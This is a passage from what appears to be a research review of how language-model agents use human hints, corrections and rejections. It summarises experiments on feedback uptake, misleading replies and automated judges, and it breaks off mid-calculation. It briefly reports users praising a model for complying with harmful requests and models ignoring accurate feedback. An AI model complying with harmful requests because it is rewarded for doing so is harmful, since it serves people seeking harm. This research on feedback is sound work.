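The rewriting result matters more for anyone who builds a harness. A correction contains enough information for a language model to turn it into a sentence. When Llama 3 was given only "no", its rewrite contained a made-up explanation of what was wrong, and Video-LLaVA's accuracy fell from 65% to 26%. A harness that expanded the analyst's "wrong" into "the cut-off should be 20 seconds" would also be adding information the analyst didn't give, so it is safer to give the agent the person's own words.

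Shahriari and colleagues conclude that no method is best for every purpose. Detailed replies suit work where accuracy matters and data are scarce, and yes/no answers suit large volumes. Most requests for hints involve the first kind of work. The drop in quality came after 75 clips in one sitting. An analyst who answers three questions a day won't reach that point, but someone who supervises a dozen agents might. The participants were mostly young people working for extra credit, with no use for the finished model, so a person who needs the pit-stop count has more reason than they did to reply carefully.

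In the video task, a detailed reply always took longer than a verdict, and anyone who watched the clip could give a detailed reply. Other tasks can differ on both points. An analyst who knows the number can type "23" as quickly as "no". A reviewer who sees only that the count is higher than the number of stops in the race can tell that something is wrong, but can't supply the cut-off. The reviewer can't give more detail than they know, so asking for a full correction would only invite a guess.

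Asking for corrections can also change what people think of the system. Shahriari and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Honeycutt and colleagues in which people corrected a simulated program that detected objects in images. Giving feedback could lower their trust in the program and their estimate of its accuracy, even when the program was improving.

### Four kinds of hint in a block-building game

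More information in a reply doesn't guarantee a better result. In 2023, Mehta and colleagues tested this in their block-building game, with a small language model as the builder. The reward measured how much the finished blocks overlapped with the target. In the first test, a program produced accurate hints from the answer key, and in the second, another model guessed the hints.

| Hint | Example | Reward with accurate hints | Reward with guessed hints | Share of guesses that were right |
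|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.26 | – | – |
| Number of blocks | "You should place 3 blocks." | 1.32 | 0.92 | 40% |
| Region | "Place the block in the top left region." | 1.39 | 1.38 | 62% |
| Number of mistakes | "2 blocks are wrong." | 1.46 | 1.67 | 70% |
| Direction | "Look left." | 1.66 | 1.74 | 30% |

All four kinds of accurate hint raised the average reward. Mehta and colleagues report a gain of about 25% from pointing out the number of mistakes, but their averages (1.26 and 1.46) give 16%. The direction hint helped most, with a gain of 32%, even though it picked out only one of four directions while the region hint picked out one of eight regions. The model could apparently use "look left" more easily, perhaps because it could adjust its first attempt.

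Even that explanation is doubtful, because the guessed directions were right only 30% of the time, barely better than chance, yet produced a higher reward than accurate ones. Mehta and colleagues suggest that a wrong hint does little harm when the first attempt was wrong anyway, and that an accurate hint can confuse a weak model. Part of the gain may also come from the chance to revise, regardless of the hint. Rewards varied so much between instructions that some of the differences could be noise. The experiment is good evidence that a model can use partial hints, but it doesn't establish which kind is best.

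Another agent tested in the game decided for itself when to ask and what to ask about. With accurate answers, its reward rose only to 1.29. The model often failed to detect when it needed help, so it lost most of the possible benefit before anyone could reply.

### How the question shapes the reply

How an agent asks for feedback affects the feedback it gets. Shahriari and colleagues report a 2009 finding by Dey, Rosenthal and Veloso that people gave better replies to specific, detailed questions than to general ones. Replies could improve further if the system also showed how uncertain it was and asked for extra details. For example, an analyst who is asked "What is wrong with my count?" has to search the whole query. If the agent instead asks "I counted stops under 25 seconds as quick. Is that the right cut-off?", the analyst can quickly check the doubtful value.

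Stanford HAI's *Is This a Deer I See?* (2022) gives the example of a photo showing a person and an unfamiliar animal. The question "What type of animal is that?" might get no answer, or a sarcastic "That's a human." The more specific "Is that a dog I see?" is more likely to get "No, that's a deer." A wrong guess in a yes-or-no question can therefore draw a full correction. However, someone in a hurry may agree with any plausible guess.

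*Socially situated artificial intelligence enables learning from human interaction* (Krishna, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes a large experiment on Instagram, in which an agent posted questions under people's photos and trained an image-recognition model on the answers. Nobody had agreed in advance to help, and many people ignored it. Over eight months and 236,000 questions, the agent learned which questions people answered, and the share of useful replies rose from 22% to 33%. When human editors reworded the agent's questions without changing what they asked, the share reached 37%, so the agent came fairly close to what people could achieve.

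Over time, the agent asked more about materials, colours and whether something was present, as in "Is that a bear?", and less about counts, what someone was doing, and reasons. Krishna and colleagues explain that people prefer questions that are easy to understand and answer, and avoid those that take effort or have several possible answers.

The researchers also ran versions of the agent with different aims. One chose questions only by how uncertain the image model was, assuming people would answer any question. Its questions became longer and harder, such as whether some tools were designed for left- or right-handed people, and its rate of useful replies fell to 12.3%. It posted about 275,000 questions and received 30,000 useful answers, while the main agent received 70,000 from fewer questions. The image model reached 31.4% accuracy with the 30,000 answers and 39.4% with the 70,000. Another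 version often produced incoherent questions, and the researchers stopped it when its rate of useful replies reached 6%.

Strangers on Instagram had nothing to gain by answering, so a colleague who is waiting for a result should reply far more often. Busy colleagues probably also prefer easy, specific questions, since these take less effort to answer. In the pit-stop task, this is a reason to ask about the cut-off rather than why the count is wrong.

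But an agent that aims only for replies learns little. Another version of Krishna and colleagues' agent did this and had the highest response rate of the automated versions. It kept asking what colour a shirt was or what time of day a photo was taken, and the answers did not improve the image model. An agent with the pit-stop query could likewise easily get a "yes" by asking whether the durations are in seconds, and still not know which stops count as quick.

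## How much hints raise accuracy

An agent that corrects its database query after a hint might have corrected it on a second attempt anyway. To measure the hint's effect, researchers have to compare that result with the same model's retry of the same task without a hint. Suppose an agent gets 60% of a set of tasks right at first, 66% after retrying alone and 81% after retrying with a hint. The hint then accounts for 15 of the 21 percentage points gained.

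How much 15 points matter depends on how many errors the retry left. A useful measure is

share of remaining errors removed = (accuracy with hint − accuracy with retry) / (1 − accuracy with retry)

In this example, the hint removed 15/34, or 44%, of the errors that a retry would have left. This figure is net of any right answers that the hint turned wrong.

### What "wrong" gives away

Many experiments use questions with a few fixed options because these are easy to mark. On a yes-or-no question, "that is wrong" gives away the answer, so a corrected answer doesn't show that the model has understood its mistake. With n options, a model that guesses at random but never repeats a rejected answer finds the right one within r retries with probability

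r / (n − 1)

If a system answers a four-option question wrongly and then guesses among the remaining options, its chance of having found the right answer is 33% after one retry, 67% after two and 100% after three. Results on such questions show more than elimination only if they beat these figures.

Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026), in *More Yap Less Meaning*, measured how much accuracy improves when a model is told only that its answer was wrong. They gave eight small models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, questions about arithmetic, logic and sport. After a wrong answer, the model received the right answer along with its own reasoning, wrote itself a hint of one to three sentences, and tried again with the hint but without the answer. Accuracy rose by 4.4 points on average. When a message saying only that the previous answer was incorrect replaced the hint, accuracy rose by an average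 of 2.45 points. More than half of the gain was therefore possible without an explanation of the mistake, although the two averages don't cover exactly the same combinations of models and questions.

The gain from "wrong" also depended on the type of question. It averaged about 1 point on two sets of arithmetic problems, where the answer could be any number, and 4.8 points on the sports questions, which had only two possible answers.

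Many of the hints were too general or self-contradictory, and accuracy rose less when hints were longer. The experiment therefore measures how well small models write hints as well as how well they use them, and it doesn't show how they would do with good advice from a person.

### Hints that contain the answer

A language model that writes hints in place of a person usually needs the answer key, and it may copy the answer into the hint. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) told their feedback model not to reveal the answer and used a program to replace any complete copy of it with "[masked]". Igitkhanian and Arakelyan had the model rewrite a hint that revealed the answer up to three times before they masked the answer.

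Neither method catches an indirect leak. If the answer is 42, a mask removes "42" but leaves "now multiply 6 by 7". In the pit-stop task, "use a cut-off two seconds lower" doesn't contain the number 23 but still reveals it.

Whether it matters that a hint contains the answer depends on the purpose of the experiment. An analyst who knows the cut-off should state it, and then the only uncertainty is whether the system will apply it. Experiments that put the correction in the hint measure uptake, which is how often the system changes its answer as a correct hint indicates. If the hint leaves out the answer, the system also has to work it out, and its accuracy is usually lower.

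Both experiments also gave feedback only after wrong answers, so accuracy could rise but not fall. In ordinary use, nobody has marked the answers in advance, so an agent will sometimes get feedback on an answer that was already right.

### An experiment with planted errors

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted errors in good answers so that they knew what a revision had to fix. They started with OpenAI's o3 model's answers to 500 difficult questions, such as programming and maths problems. A language model then wrote four flawed versions of each answer, 2,000 in total. One version reversed a cause and its effect, one removed an essential detail, one swapped a name or number for a similar one, and one reversed a logical condition. In one example, the model shortened a database command so that the command deleted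 every user instead of only the inactive ones. Human annotators checked 64 of the flawed answers and confirmed that 92% were wrong.

The same language model wrote three replies to each flawed answer in the style of a hurried user. The shortest said only that the answer was wrong ("Nope."), another identified the mistake without correcting it ("I think you mixed up cause and effect."), and the fullest gave the correction ("Other way around, X causes Y.").

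Two models, Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B, revised the flawed answers with and without these replies. When there was no reply, the prompt still asked them to retry by looking for gaps and inaccuracies, but it didn't confirm that there was an error. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was given the right correction and judged whether each revision had fixed the planted error. Its verdicts agreed well with those of human annotators (0.81 out of 1).

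| Reply | Errors fixed by Gemini 3 Flash | Errors fixed by Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| "Wrong" | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| Names the problem | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| Gives the correction | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The full correction raised the larger model's score by 9 points and the smaller model's by 32, but it removed a similar share of each model's errors, 68% for the larger and 62% for the smaller. The paper's text gives different scores for the smaller model, 77.9% with the correction and 42.7% without, but the scores in the table match the averages across the four types of error.

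The larger model gained less because it could find most of these errors itself. For example, a model that knows two software libraries can notice, on rereading its answer, that it recommended the wrong one. HiL-Bench's database tasks depend on facts that rereading would not reveal, such as the pit-stop cut-off, and supplying those facts raised success from almost nothing to more than 85%. A correct reply can raise success rates by anything from a few points to more than 80, depending largely on what the model could have found alone.

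The weaker replies helped less, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested them on only 400 answers each. Their appendix reports the larger model separately. In this comparison, it fixed 81.7% of the errors without a reply, 84.9% after "wrong" and 90.9% after a reply that named the problem. For errors that reversed cause and effect, however, "wrong" lowered the rate from 84.8% to 79.6%. This difference of about five answers may be due to chance, but it is also plausible that a model told only that something is wrong will sometimes change a part that was right.

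### Feedback from real conversations

To see whether the benefit carries over to real users, Don-Yehiya and colleagues took 1,000 critical comments from collections of real chats. They kept only comments that would improve the answer for anyone, such as a factual correction, and left out personal wishes, such as a request for a vegan version of a pasta recipe.

The larger model dealt with the user's complaint in 89% of cases when it saw the comment and in 70% when it did not. The smaller model did so in 53% and 26%. These gains of 19 and 27 points are similar to those from the planted errors, but the evidence is weaker. No right answer was known, so the judge could assess only whether the revision did what the user had asked, and the user may have been mistaken. The judge also agreed poorly with human annotators (0.24).

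### Why automated judges missed the gains

Earlier research had found that comments like these hardly improved a model's answers. Don-Yehiya and colleagues attribute this to how researchers compared the answers. Researchers often have a language model judge which of two answers is better without showing it the user's comment. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues used this method on the larger model's revisions of planted errors, the judge preferred the revision made without feedback in 37.8% of comparisons, preferred the one made with feedback in 27.2%, and rated the rest as ties.

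That preference can be reasonable when both revisions fixed the error and one is better written. The researchers therefore looked at the 205 cases where only the revision made with feedback fixed the error. The judge chose that revision in just 54.6% of them, and in 34% of the equivalent cases from real conversations.

The judge preferred an original answer to a copy with one planted error at least 96.6% of the time. Comparing two revisions is harder because they differ in many places, and a polished style can outweigh one wrong detail. With feedback, the model made more changes to content and fewer to tone and layout than it did without feedback.

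Another cause is that a judge tends to miss errors it couldn't fix itself. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash judge pairs of revisions by the smaller model. In each pair, only the revision made with feedback was correct. Gemini chose that revision in 87.7% of pairs when it had fixed the same error without help, but in 72.2% when it had needed feedback.

In the pit-stop query, if one report used 25 seconds and the other used 23, such a judge without the analyst's definition would probably choose the better-looking report. A harness that uses a model to decide whether to keep a revision could therefore reject one that correctly applies a hint. It is safer to check for the specific change the person requested.

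### Minecraft players as experts

In these experiments, language models wrote the replies or people had written them for other purposes. In *Requesting Expert Reasoning*, Wang, He and Lu (2026) had ten experienced players help a Minecraft agent while it worked. The agent had to make objects such as a stone pickaxe, which takes six to nine dependent steps. It didn't know basic facts about the game, such as that stone can be mined only with a pickaxe and is easiest to find by digging down. When a step timed out, the agent tried to correct itself, and after more than three failures in a row it asked a player for help.

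| Version | Success on medium tasks | Success on hard tasks | Player's time per hard task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 64% | 10% | – |
| Player reads the agent's log | 86% | 68% | 310 seconds |
| Trained questioner, smaller model | 94% | 78% | 122 seconds |
| Trained questioner, larger model | 96% | 82% | 79 seconds |

The agent working alone also retried after failures, so the comparison is fair. Most of the gain on hard tasks came from the players' knowledge, since advice based on the raw log alone raised success from 10% to 68%. The players could also tell the agent exactly what to do next, as the hints in some escape games do, so part of the success was due to them.

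In the other two versions, a second language model questioned the player and turned the replies into a plan for the agent. The researchers had trained this model on general-knowledge questions, not on Minecraft. With the larger questioner, the success rate on hard tasks was 14 points higher than with the log, and players spent about a quarter as much time. The experiment doesn't show how much of the difference came from better questions and how much from a better plan. The experiment was also small. If the 15 tasks were evenly divided between easy, medium and hard, each level had 50 runs, and the two questioners differed by two runs on hard tasks.

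The gain also depended on the agent asking in time. In a test with the stone pickaxe, letting the agent fail three times before asking, instead of once, cut the player's share of the total time from nearly 30% to 10%. When the agent was allowed more than three failures, the success rate fell sharply.

### Earlier experiments with human tutors

Shi, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Solve Olympiad Programming?*, tested human hints on 15 competition problems that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had never solved, even with automatic help such as test results from earlier attempts and solutions to similar problems. A tutor who had the official solutions pointed out mistakes in general terms, for example by telling the model that it was using the wrong algorithm. With these hints, GPT-4 solved 13 of the 15 problems and GPT-3.5 solved none.

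The improvement from 0% to 87% probably overstates the effect of the hints. Because Shi and colleagues chose problems that GPT-4 had always failed, they would have included some that it had failed by chance. With a tutor, GPT-4 had three attempts per problem and up to five versions of the program in each attempt, but the study did not run a matching set of attempts without a tutor. Some hints also came close to the solution. In one, the tutor asked whether GPT-4 could use the order of the cows in the problem to calculate the number of steps directly.

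GPT-3.5 received the same kind of help and still failed, which is some evidence that the hints didn't simply contain the solutions. Both models are long out of date, but the contrast is still useful because they started from the same score, and only the hints revealed that GPT-4 was much closer to solving the problems.

In the planted-error experiment, by contrast, the weaker model gained more because the replies left less work to do. A weak model can copy a correction such as "it should be True, not False", and it has more errors to correct. After a reply such as "you are using the wrong algorithm", the model still has to find the right algorithm and write a new program.

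In *InterFeedback* (Zhao, Pei and colleagues, 2025), a trained person gave hints to four leading models of the time on 120 tasks, most of them visual puzzles. The person gave a short explanation after the first wrong answer, a longer one after the second and the answer itself after the third. OpenAI's o1 scored 46.7% before any feedback, though the abstract suggests that this score, which it gives as below 50%, includes feedback.

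Two rounds of hints fixed between 57% and 68% of each model's original errors. Most of the tasks had four options, and on those a model that guessed by elimination would fix 67% of its errors in two rounds. Zhao and colleagues saw o1 go through the options this way when it couldn't solve a puzzle. The study had no comparison group that was told only "wrong", so we can't tell whether the person's explanations helped.

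In a test of ten smaller models, other language models wrote the hints. Most of the ten corrected more of their errors after an explanation from GPT-4o than after being told only "wrong", but there were exceptions. On a set of visual maths problems, Qwen2-VL-7B corrected 66.8% of its errors after an explanation and 72.2% after "wrong" alone. When a weaker model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote the explanations, several models corrected fewer errors with them than with "wrong" alone. MiniCPM-V, for instance, corrected 16.6% of its errors with an explanation and 25.4% without one.

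### Why correct feedback leaves errors behind

Even repeated, accurate feedback doesn't correct every error. Jiang and colleagues gave five models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to ten rounds of feedback on nine sets of questions. The feedback came from GPT-4.1 mini, which had the right answer, all the earlier attempts and, for some sets, a full solution. Accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off.

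Accuracy stopped short of the ceiling the researchers calculated, which is the accuracy of a model that made full use of the feedback. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, even the best models ended 15 to 25 points below the ceiling. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, the gap was 3 to 8 points.

The content of the feedback mattered. With explanations, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on the AIME problems, 26.7 points more than with "wrong" alone. The set has only 30 problems, so this is a difference of eight problems. On the science questions, it reached 96.5% with explanations, 10.6 points more than the roughly 86% it reached with "wrong" alone. These questions have four options, so elimination could explain much of the 86%.

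Jiang and colleagues then had another language model sort the problems that Claude still got wrong after ten rounds. In 63% to 100% of these cases, depending on the question set, the feedback was clear and accurate and Claude had failed to use it. In most of the others, the feedback was faulty. Human annotators agreed with 96% of the labels they checked.

On multiple-choice questions, models often stuck to one or two options no matter how many times the feedback rejected them. A model that never repeated a rejected option would solve any four-option question within three retries. Jiang and colleagues enforced this rule with a program that drew 25 answers from the model, discarded those the feedback had already rejected and picked one of the rest at random. This raised accuracy, but not to the ceiling. Increasing the randomness of the model's output without discarding answers made little difference.

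The researchers also looked for the cause. Models that were more confident in their first answer were no less likely to correct it. Answers about familiar topics, measured by views of the relevant Wikipedia pages, were no harder to correct than answers about obscure ones, and the number of reasoning steps made little difference. Different models got stuck on different questions. This suggests that a harness could give the same hint to another model when the first one fails, although the study didn't test this.

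The researchers call the problem "feedback resistance", but some of it may be lack of ability. One of their tasks was multiplication in hexadecimal, which uses 16 digits instead of ten. No model got more than 20% of these problems right after ten rounds. A model could follow every comment on such a calculation and still make new mistakes each time.

These results are compatible with the 95.6% in the planted-error experiment, where the replies stated the correction. Jiang and colleagues hid the answer, so their models had more left to work out. Their models were also older, and newer ones may make better use of the same feedback.

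### How revisions go wrong

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *In-Place Feedback*, describe three ways a revision can fail. The model may spoil a part that was right, ignore the feedback and repeat its previous output, or apply the correction and then make a new mistake further on. If the analyst replies "use 23 seconds", the agent might rewrite the query and drop the condition that limits it to one season, resubmit the query with 25 seconds, or put in 23 and then calculate a percentage from the old count.

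To measure these failures, Choi and colleagues used logic puzzles in which the model fills in a grid, so that a program could check every cell. In each round, the feedback named up to two or four wrong cells and gave their correct values. In the early rounds, the models used the feedback fairly well but also changed correct cells. Later they left more correct cells alone but accepted fewer corrections. After the first few rounds, they rarely fixed an error that the feedback hadn't mentioned.

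Users often start a new chat when a conversation goes badly. The researchers tested a similar reset by deleting all the history except the puzzle, the latest answer and the feedback on it. The models still failed to apply the corrections properly.

### Repairs in ordinary conversations

In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) analysed 249,834 conversations between people and the Claude chatbot from April and May 2026. A language model labelled the conversations, so the Stanford researchers saw only grouped results. Some form of friction occurred in 49.7% of the conversations, and users tried to recover in 78.7% of those. Some recovery strategies worked considerably better than others.

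Shao and colleagues found that friction usually came from failures by both the user and the model, not the model alone, and that it sometimes led to a clearer request or a better result. This productive friction was most common in demanding work such as legal drafting and debugging. The study can't show how much a user's reply improved the outcome, because it has no matching conversations in which the model tried again without a reply. Users who explained a problem in detail may also have had problems that were easier to explain.

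The researchers tested the labels only lightly. They adjusted the instructions for each label until the model agreed with them on ten sample conversations, which doesn't show how accurate the model was on new ones.

People rejected the output altogether in only 1% to 2% of conversations. They most often reworked it substantially, in 46% to 60% of conversations, depending on how much was at stake.

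### Editing the error in place

Choi and colleagues propose a way for the model to build on such rework. The person edits the model's answer instead of sending a comment, correcting the wrong passage and deleting whatever depends on it. The model then continues from that point as if it had written the correction itself. In the pit-stop task, the analyst would change 25 to 23 in the query and delete the old count, and the agent would continue by running the corrected query.

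The researchers compared editing with ordinary comments on maths, science and general-knowledge questions, using three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-5-mini played the person, finding the first serious mistake and correcting it through either a comment or an edit. After ten rounds, every model was more accurate with edits than with comments on every set of questions. The smallest model, Gemma 3, reached 53% on the science questions with edits, almost twice its score with comments. Editing also cut the text that the models read and wrote by 79%, since they no longer rewrote the parts that were right.

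In the later rounds of the logic puzzles, the models accepted more corrections when these came as edits rather than comments, and they fixed more of the errors that nobody had pointed out. In the early rounds, edits sometimes did worse than comments. The feedback covered only some of the wrong cells, so the remaining text could still contain errors that the model built on.

Gumaan found that small models are more likely to repeat a failed call when it is in the history, which may explain the advantage of editing. An edit removes the mistake from the history, whereas a comment leaves it there for the model to copy. The new-chat test fits this explanation too, because the new chat still included the latest wrong answer. But neither study tested whether copying causes the failures that Choi and colleagues observed.

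Editing a query takes more knowledge than commenting on it. A reviewer who knows only that the count is too high, for example, can't edit the query. The editor also does part of the model's work, so the final accuracy is partly due to the editor.

Deleting a step from an agent's history doesn't undo what the step did, a further difficulty that Choi and colleagues did not test. If the agent has already cancelled a flight, deleting that step would wrongly imply that the booking still exists. Editing is therefore safest for steps that the agent can repeat without consequences, such as a read-only database query. For other steps, the harness would have to keep a record of what actually happened.

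## How often people's replies mislead

A comment on a query, or an edit to it, only helps if the person who makes it is right. Most of the experiments on hints guaranteed this by taking the feedback from an answer key, which an analyst at work doesn't have. A person's reply can fall short in four ways.

| Defect | In the pit-stop task | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting a correct answer | The agent used 23 seconds, and the analyst replies "That's wrong." | Give up a correct count |
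| Proposing a wrong correction | "Use 20 seconds." | Produce a wrong count that seems to have the analyst's approval |
| Omitting the needed fact | The agent used 25 seconds, and the analyst replies "Still wrong." | Guess again or ask again |
| Stating a preference as an error | "This is wrong, I need a chart." | Look for a mistake in a correct count |

Researchers have measured how often people reject correct answers and how often they omit a needed fact, but in different tasks and with different people, so the rates can't be combined into one figure. Much less evidence exists about wrong corrections and about preferences stated as errors. Counting failed tasks can't provide that evidence, because an agent can fail after a good reply. Baumann and colleagues, for example, describe a coding session in which the agent kept changing the wrong animation setting despite the user's correction.

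### Rejecting a correct answer

In *Learning to Learn Semantic Parsers from Natural Language Supervision*, Labutov, Yang and Mitchell (2019) collected 4,321 replies to a program that turned questions about emails and people's careers into formal queries. Online workers saw a question, such as how many places Brad had worked before September 10th, and the program's restatement, "find employment Brad had, prior to September 10th". They confirmed or corrected the restatement. In this case, the worker replied that the program should also count the places. The researchers knew the right query for each question, so they could check the replies.

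About 4% of all replies corrected a query that was already right, and about 1% accepted a query that was wrong. Workers missed more errors when the query was complex, but complexity had little effect on how often they rejected a correct one.

Both figures are shares of all replies, so they don't directly show how far an agent can trust a correction. Most replies made exactly one correction, so at least half corrected something, and at most about 8% of the corrections were mistaken. That is a low rate, but the task was easy because the workers saw the question and the restatement side by side and didn't need to know anything about Brad. Labutov and colleagues also included the program's second and third guesses at each question, so many of the queries really were wrong.

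That last detail matters because the share of mistaken rejections depends on how often the system is right. Let A be the system's accuracy, r the chance that a person rejects a right answer and d the chance that the person rejects a wrong one. Then

share of rejections that are mistaken = A r / (A r + (1 − A) d)

Suppose an analyst rejects 5% of an agent's right answers and 95% of its wrong ones. If the agent is right half the time, 5% of the analyst's rejections are mistaken. If the agent is right 90% of the time, that share rises to 32%, and at 95% it reaches 50%, even though the analyst is just as accurate as before. An agent should therefore give less weight to "that's wrong" on tasks where it rarely fails. An agent that asks only when it is probably wrong will receive fewer mistaken rejections than one that submits every answer for review.

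### When people miss a mistake

An answer is harder to judge when judging it takes knowledge the person may not have. In *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), online workers answered multiple-choice questions about maths, physics and moral reasoning with the help of a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b.

Some of the workers answered each question alone before they consulted the chatbot. After the conversation, they changed 54% of their wrong answers to right ones and 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. The chatbot helped overall, but an agent that asks a person to check its work could similarly persuade someone who had the right answer to confirm a wrong one.

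People did catch some mistakes. Chang and colleagues took questions that a model answered correctly less than 10% of the time on its own, and looked at the conversations in which the person still reached the right answer. GPT-4o had supplied that answer in 49% of these conversations and Llama in 43%. In the rest, the person answered correctly even though the model had given a wrong answer or none.

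These percentages don't show what share of a chatbot's errors people catch, because they leave out every conversation in which the person accepted a wrong answer. If there were 100 conversations about such questions, the person might accept the model's mistake in 90, the model might find the right answer in 5, and the person might find it in the other 5. People would then account for half of the successes but catch only about 5% of the mistakes. The study is still good evidence that people sometimes correct a chatbot, particularly a weak one.

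The rate of wrong corrections is even harder to establish. Labutov and colleagues could tell when a worker had corrected a query that was already right, but they did not know how many errors each wrong query contained, so they could not tell whether a reply had fixed them all. An analyst who replies "use 20 seconds" to a query with a cut-off of 25 can be right that the query is wrong and still give the agent a wrong number.

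### Leaving out the needed fact

People can also know the answer and not say it. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measures this with Ask2Decide, a benchmark in which an agent makes plans such as delivery routes or nurses' rosters. The agent receives a request and incomplete records. An operator, either a person or a simulated user, has notes about the day's circumstances that are missing from the records, such as that vehicle 1 must be back at the depot by 10:00. The agent can question the operator, submit a plan and revise it up to twice if the operator rejects it.

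Nineteen people played the operator in 79 sessions. When the agent submitted a wrong plan, 43% of their replies said it was wrong or gave a hint without stating the fact that would correct it. A language model with ordinary instructions left that fact out of only 7% of its replies.

Participants had the facts in writing, and the program could show them whether a plan would work, so ignorance doesn't explain the 43%. The rules may explain part of it. Participants had to answer only questions about specific objects, so that an agent couldn't get every note by asking whether there was anything else to know. Some may have thought they shouldn't volunteer a fact after a bad plan. But the simulated operator had the same rules, and it nearly always included the fact. People were also brief in general, and half of their replies were no longer than "no, still wrong" (15 characters).

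The 43% applies to reactions to a wrong plan, not to answers to direct questions. People did pass on facts, disclosing an average of 1.4 notes per reply, slightly more than the simulated operator. After a "no" without an explanation, an agent may therefore do better to ask a direct question, such as when vehicle 1 has to be back, than to submit another plan.

How much an omission matters depends on the fact. Tang and colleagues calculate this with a measure called regret. They first give every plan a loss, which is 0 for the best possible plan, 1 for a plan that nobody could carry out, and otherwise the fraction by which the plan falls short of the best one. The regret of a missing fact is the loss that even the safest plan risks:

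regret = the lowest value, over all plans, of max(loss if the fact is true, loss if it is not)

If the same plan is best whatever the missing fact turns out to be, the agent loses nothing by not knowing it, so the regret is zero. In one task, a sweet maker must choose a blend of ingredients after two prices have changed, both of which reduce the profit. The new price of glucose syrup doesn't change the best blend, so the regret from not knowing it is zero once the other facts are known, and an operator who forgets it does no harm. The new price of maltose does change the best blend, and its regret is 0.093.

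The agents were poor at telling facts that affected the plan from similar-sounding facts that did not. Tang and colleagues tested four models on 43 tasks, using a simulated operator adjusted to reply more like the participants. Before submitting a plan, GPT-6.1 Sol, the best of the four, learned 52% of the facts that mattered and 41% of those that didn't. On a group of larger tasks, it asked 11 questions per task and learned 37% of the facts that mattered and 39% of those that didn't. Across all the tasks, 58% of its first plans were unworkable. Its average loss was 0.60 when it had to ask for facts, compared with 0.03 when it knew them all from the start.

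An incomplete reply can still help. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost no questions, and 98% of its first plans were unworkable. After up to two rejections, the share fell to 58%. Some replies contained the missing fact, but even a bare rejection showed that the model's records were out of date.

People leave out facts at the start of a conversation too. Chang and colleagues examined more than 300 conversations in which GPT-4o always answered the question correctly on its own but the person ended up with a wrong answer. During these conversations, GPT-4o gave the right answer only 36% of the time. In 69% of them, the person's first message did not closely repeat the question. Often the person asked a related but ambiguous question, such as a maths problem missing a necessary number.

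### Differences of taste and deliberate misuse

It is hard to tell whether a complaint is mistaken when there is no fixed standard for a good answer. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a chatbot that Meta opened to the American public, with buttons to like or dislike each message. Crowdworkers, who are paid for small online tasks, judged a sample of these messages and agreed with 70% of the users' likes and 79% of their dislikes.

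These rates depend heavily on how the researchers counted votes. Three crowdworkers judged each message, and Shuster and colleagues counted it as disliked if any of them disliked it. If each crowdworker has a 10% chance of disliking a good message, this rule marks the message as disliked 27% of the time, while a majority vote would do so 3% of the time. Compared with a majority vote, the rule therefore makes users' dislikes look more justified and their likes less justified.

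In a larger follow-up on the same chatbot, *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) used majority votes. They also separated ordinary conversations from adversarial ones, in which a safety filter had flagged more than 5% of the messages. About a quarter were adversarial. The table shows the share of the chatbot's messages that crowdworkers rated as good.

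| User's reaction to the message | Ordinary conversations | Adversarial conversations |
|---|---|---|
| No reaction | 84.8% | 76.6% |
| Like | 91.7% | 80.9% |
| Dislike: off topic | 38.8% | 35.6% |
| Dislike: inappropriate | 44.0% | 50.0% |
| Dislike: nonsensical | 54.4% | 48.2% |
| Dislike: other reason | 71.1% | 65.9% |

Crowdworkers rated as good about 50% of the messages that users disliked in ordinary conversations and 45% in adversarial ones, weighted by how often users gave each reason for their dislike. These percentages aren't error rates, because much of the talk was casual and a user who was tired of a subject could fairly call another message about it off topic. This disagreement is the closest measure in these studies of how often people state preferences as errors, but it also includes careless clicks and real mistakes by users or crowdworkers.

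Xu and colleagues conclude that much of the feedback users gave in adversarial conversations was genuine. Crowdworkers rated only 45.5% of users' own messages as good in these conversations, against 75.4% in ordinary ones, but users' dislikes were about as reliable in both. Likes were less informative in adversarial conversations, where a liked message was only 4 percentage points more likely to be good than one without a reaction, compared with 7 points in ordinary conversations.

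Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that some users praised a model for giving in to harmful requests, to encourage it to continue. Such praise is sincere, since the users got what they wanted, but training a model on it would reinforce the wrong behaviour.

The same study tested whether the content of complaints helps a model write a better answer. GPT-4o-mini either rewrote the criticised answer using the user's complaint or answered the original request again from scratch. On one collection of chats, a scoring model that was given the complaint preferred the rewritten answer in 48% of comparisons, so the complaint gave no visible advantage. The users may still have been right, because automated judges can overlook corrections, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues showed with planted errors, and a complaint may reflect one person's wishes.

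None of these studies counted deliberately false hints. The public could use the chatbot for entertainment, and some people enjoyed provoking it. An analyst waiting for a count of pit stops has little reason to lie about the cut-off, so deliberately false hints are probably much rarer at work. They could be more common for an agent that takes replies from strangers, and developers of such systems often filter feedback before using it.

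### Pushback as evidence

When a person objects to being told by the system that they are wrong, how much the system should lower its confidence depends on whether people object more often when it is mistaken than when it is right.

Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, searched WildChat, a large public collection of chatbot conversations, for replies in which the chatbot clearly challenged something the user had claimed. Huang counted users as pushing back if their next message doubted, disputed or rejected the challenge. A language model judged whether each challenge was correct. Among users who replied, 19.3% pushed back against challenges judged correct and 23.8% against challenges judged incorrect.

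Suppose a system is 80% sure that its challenge is correct, and the user pushes back. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should become

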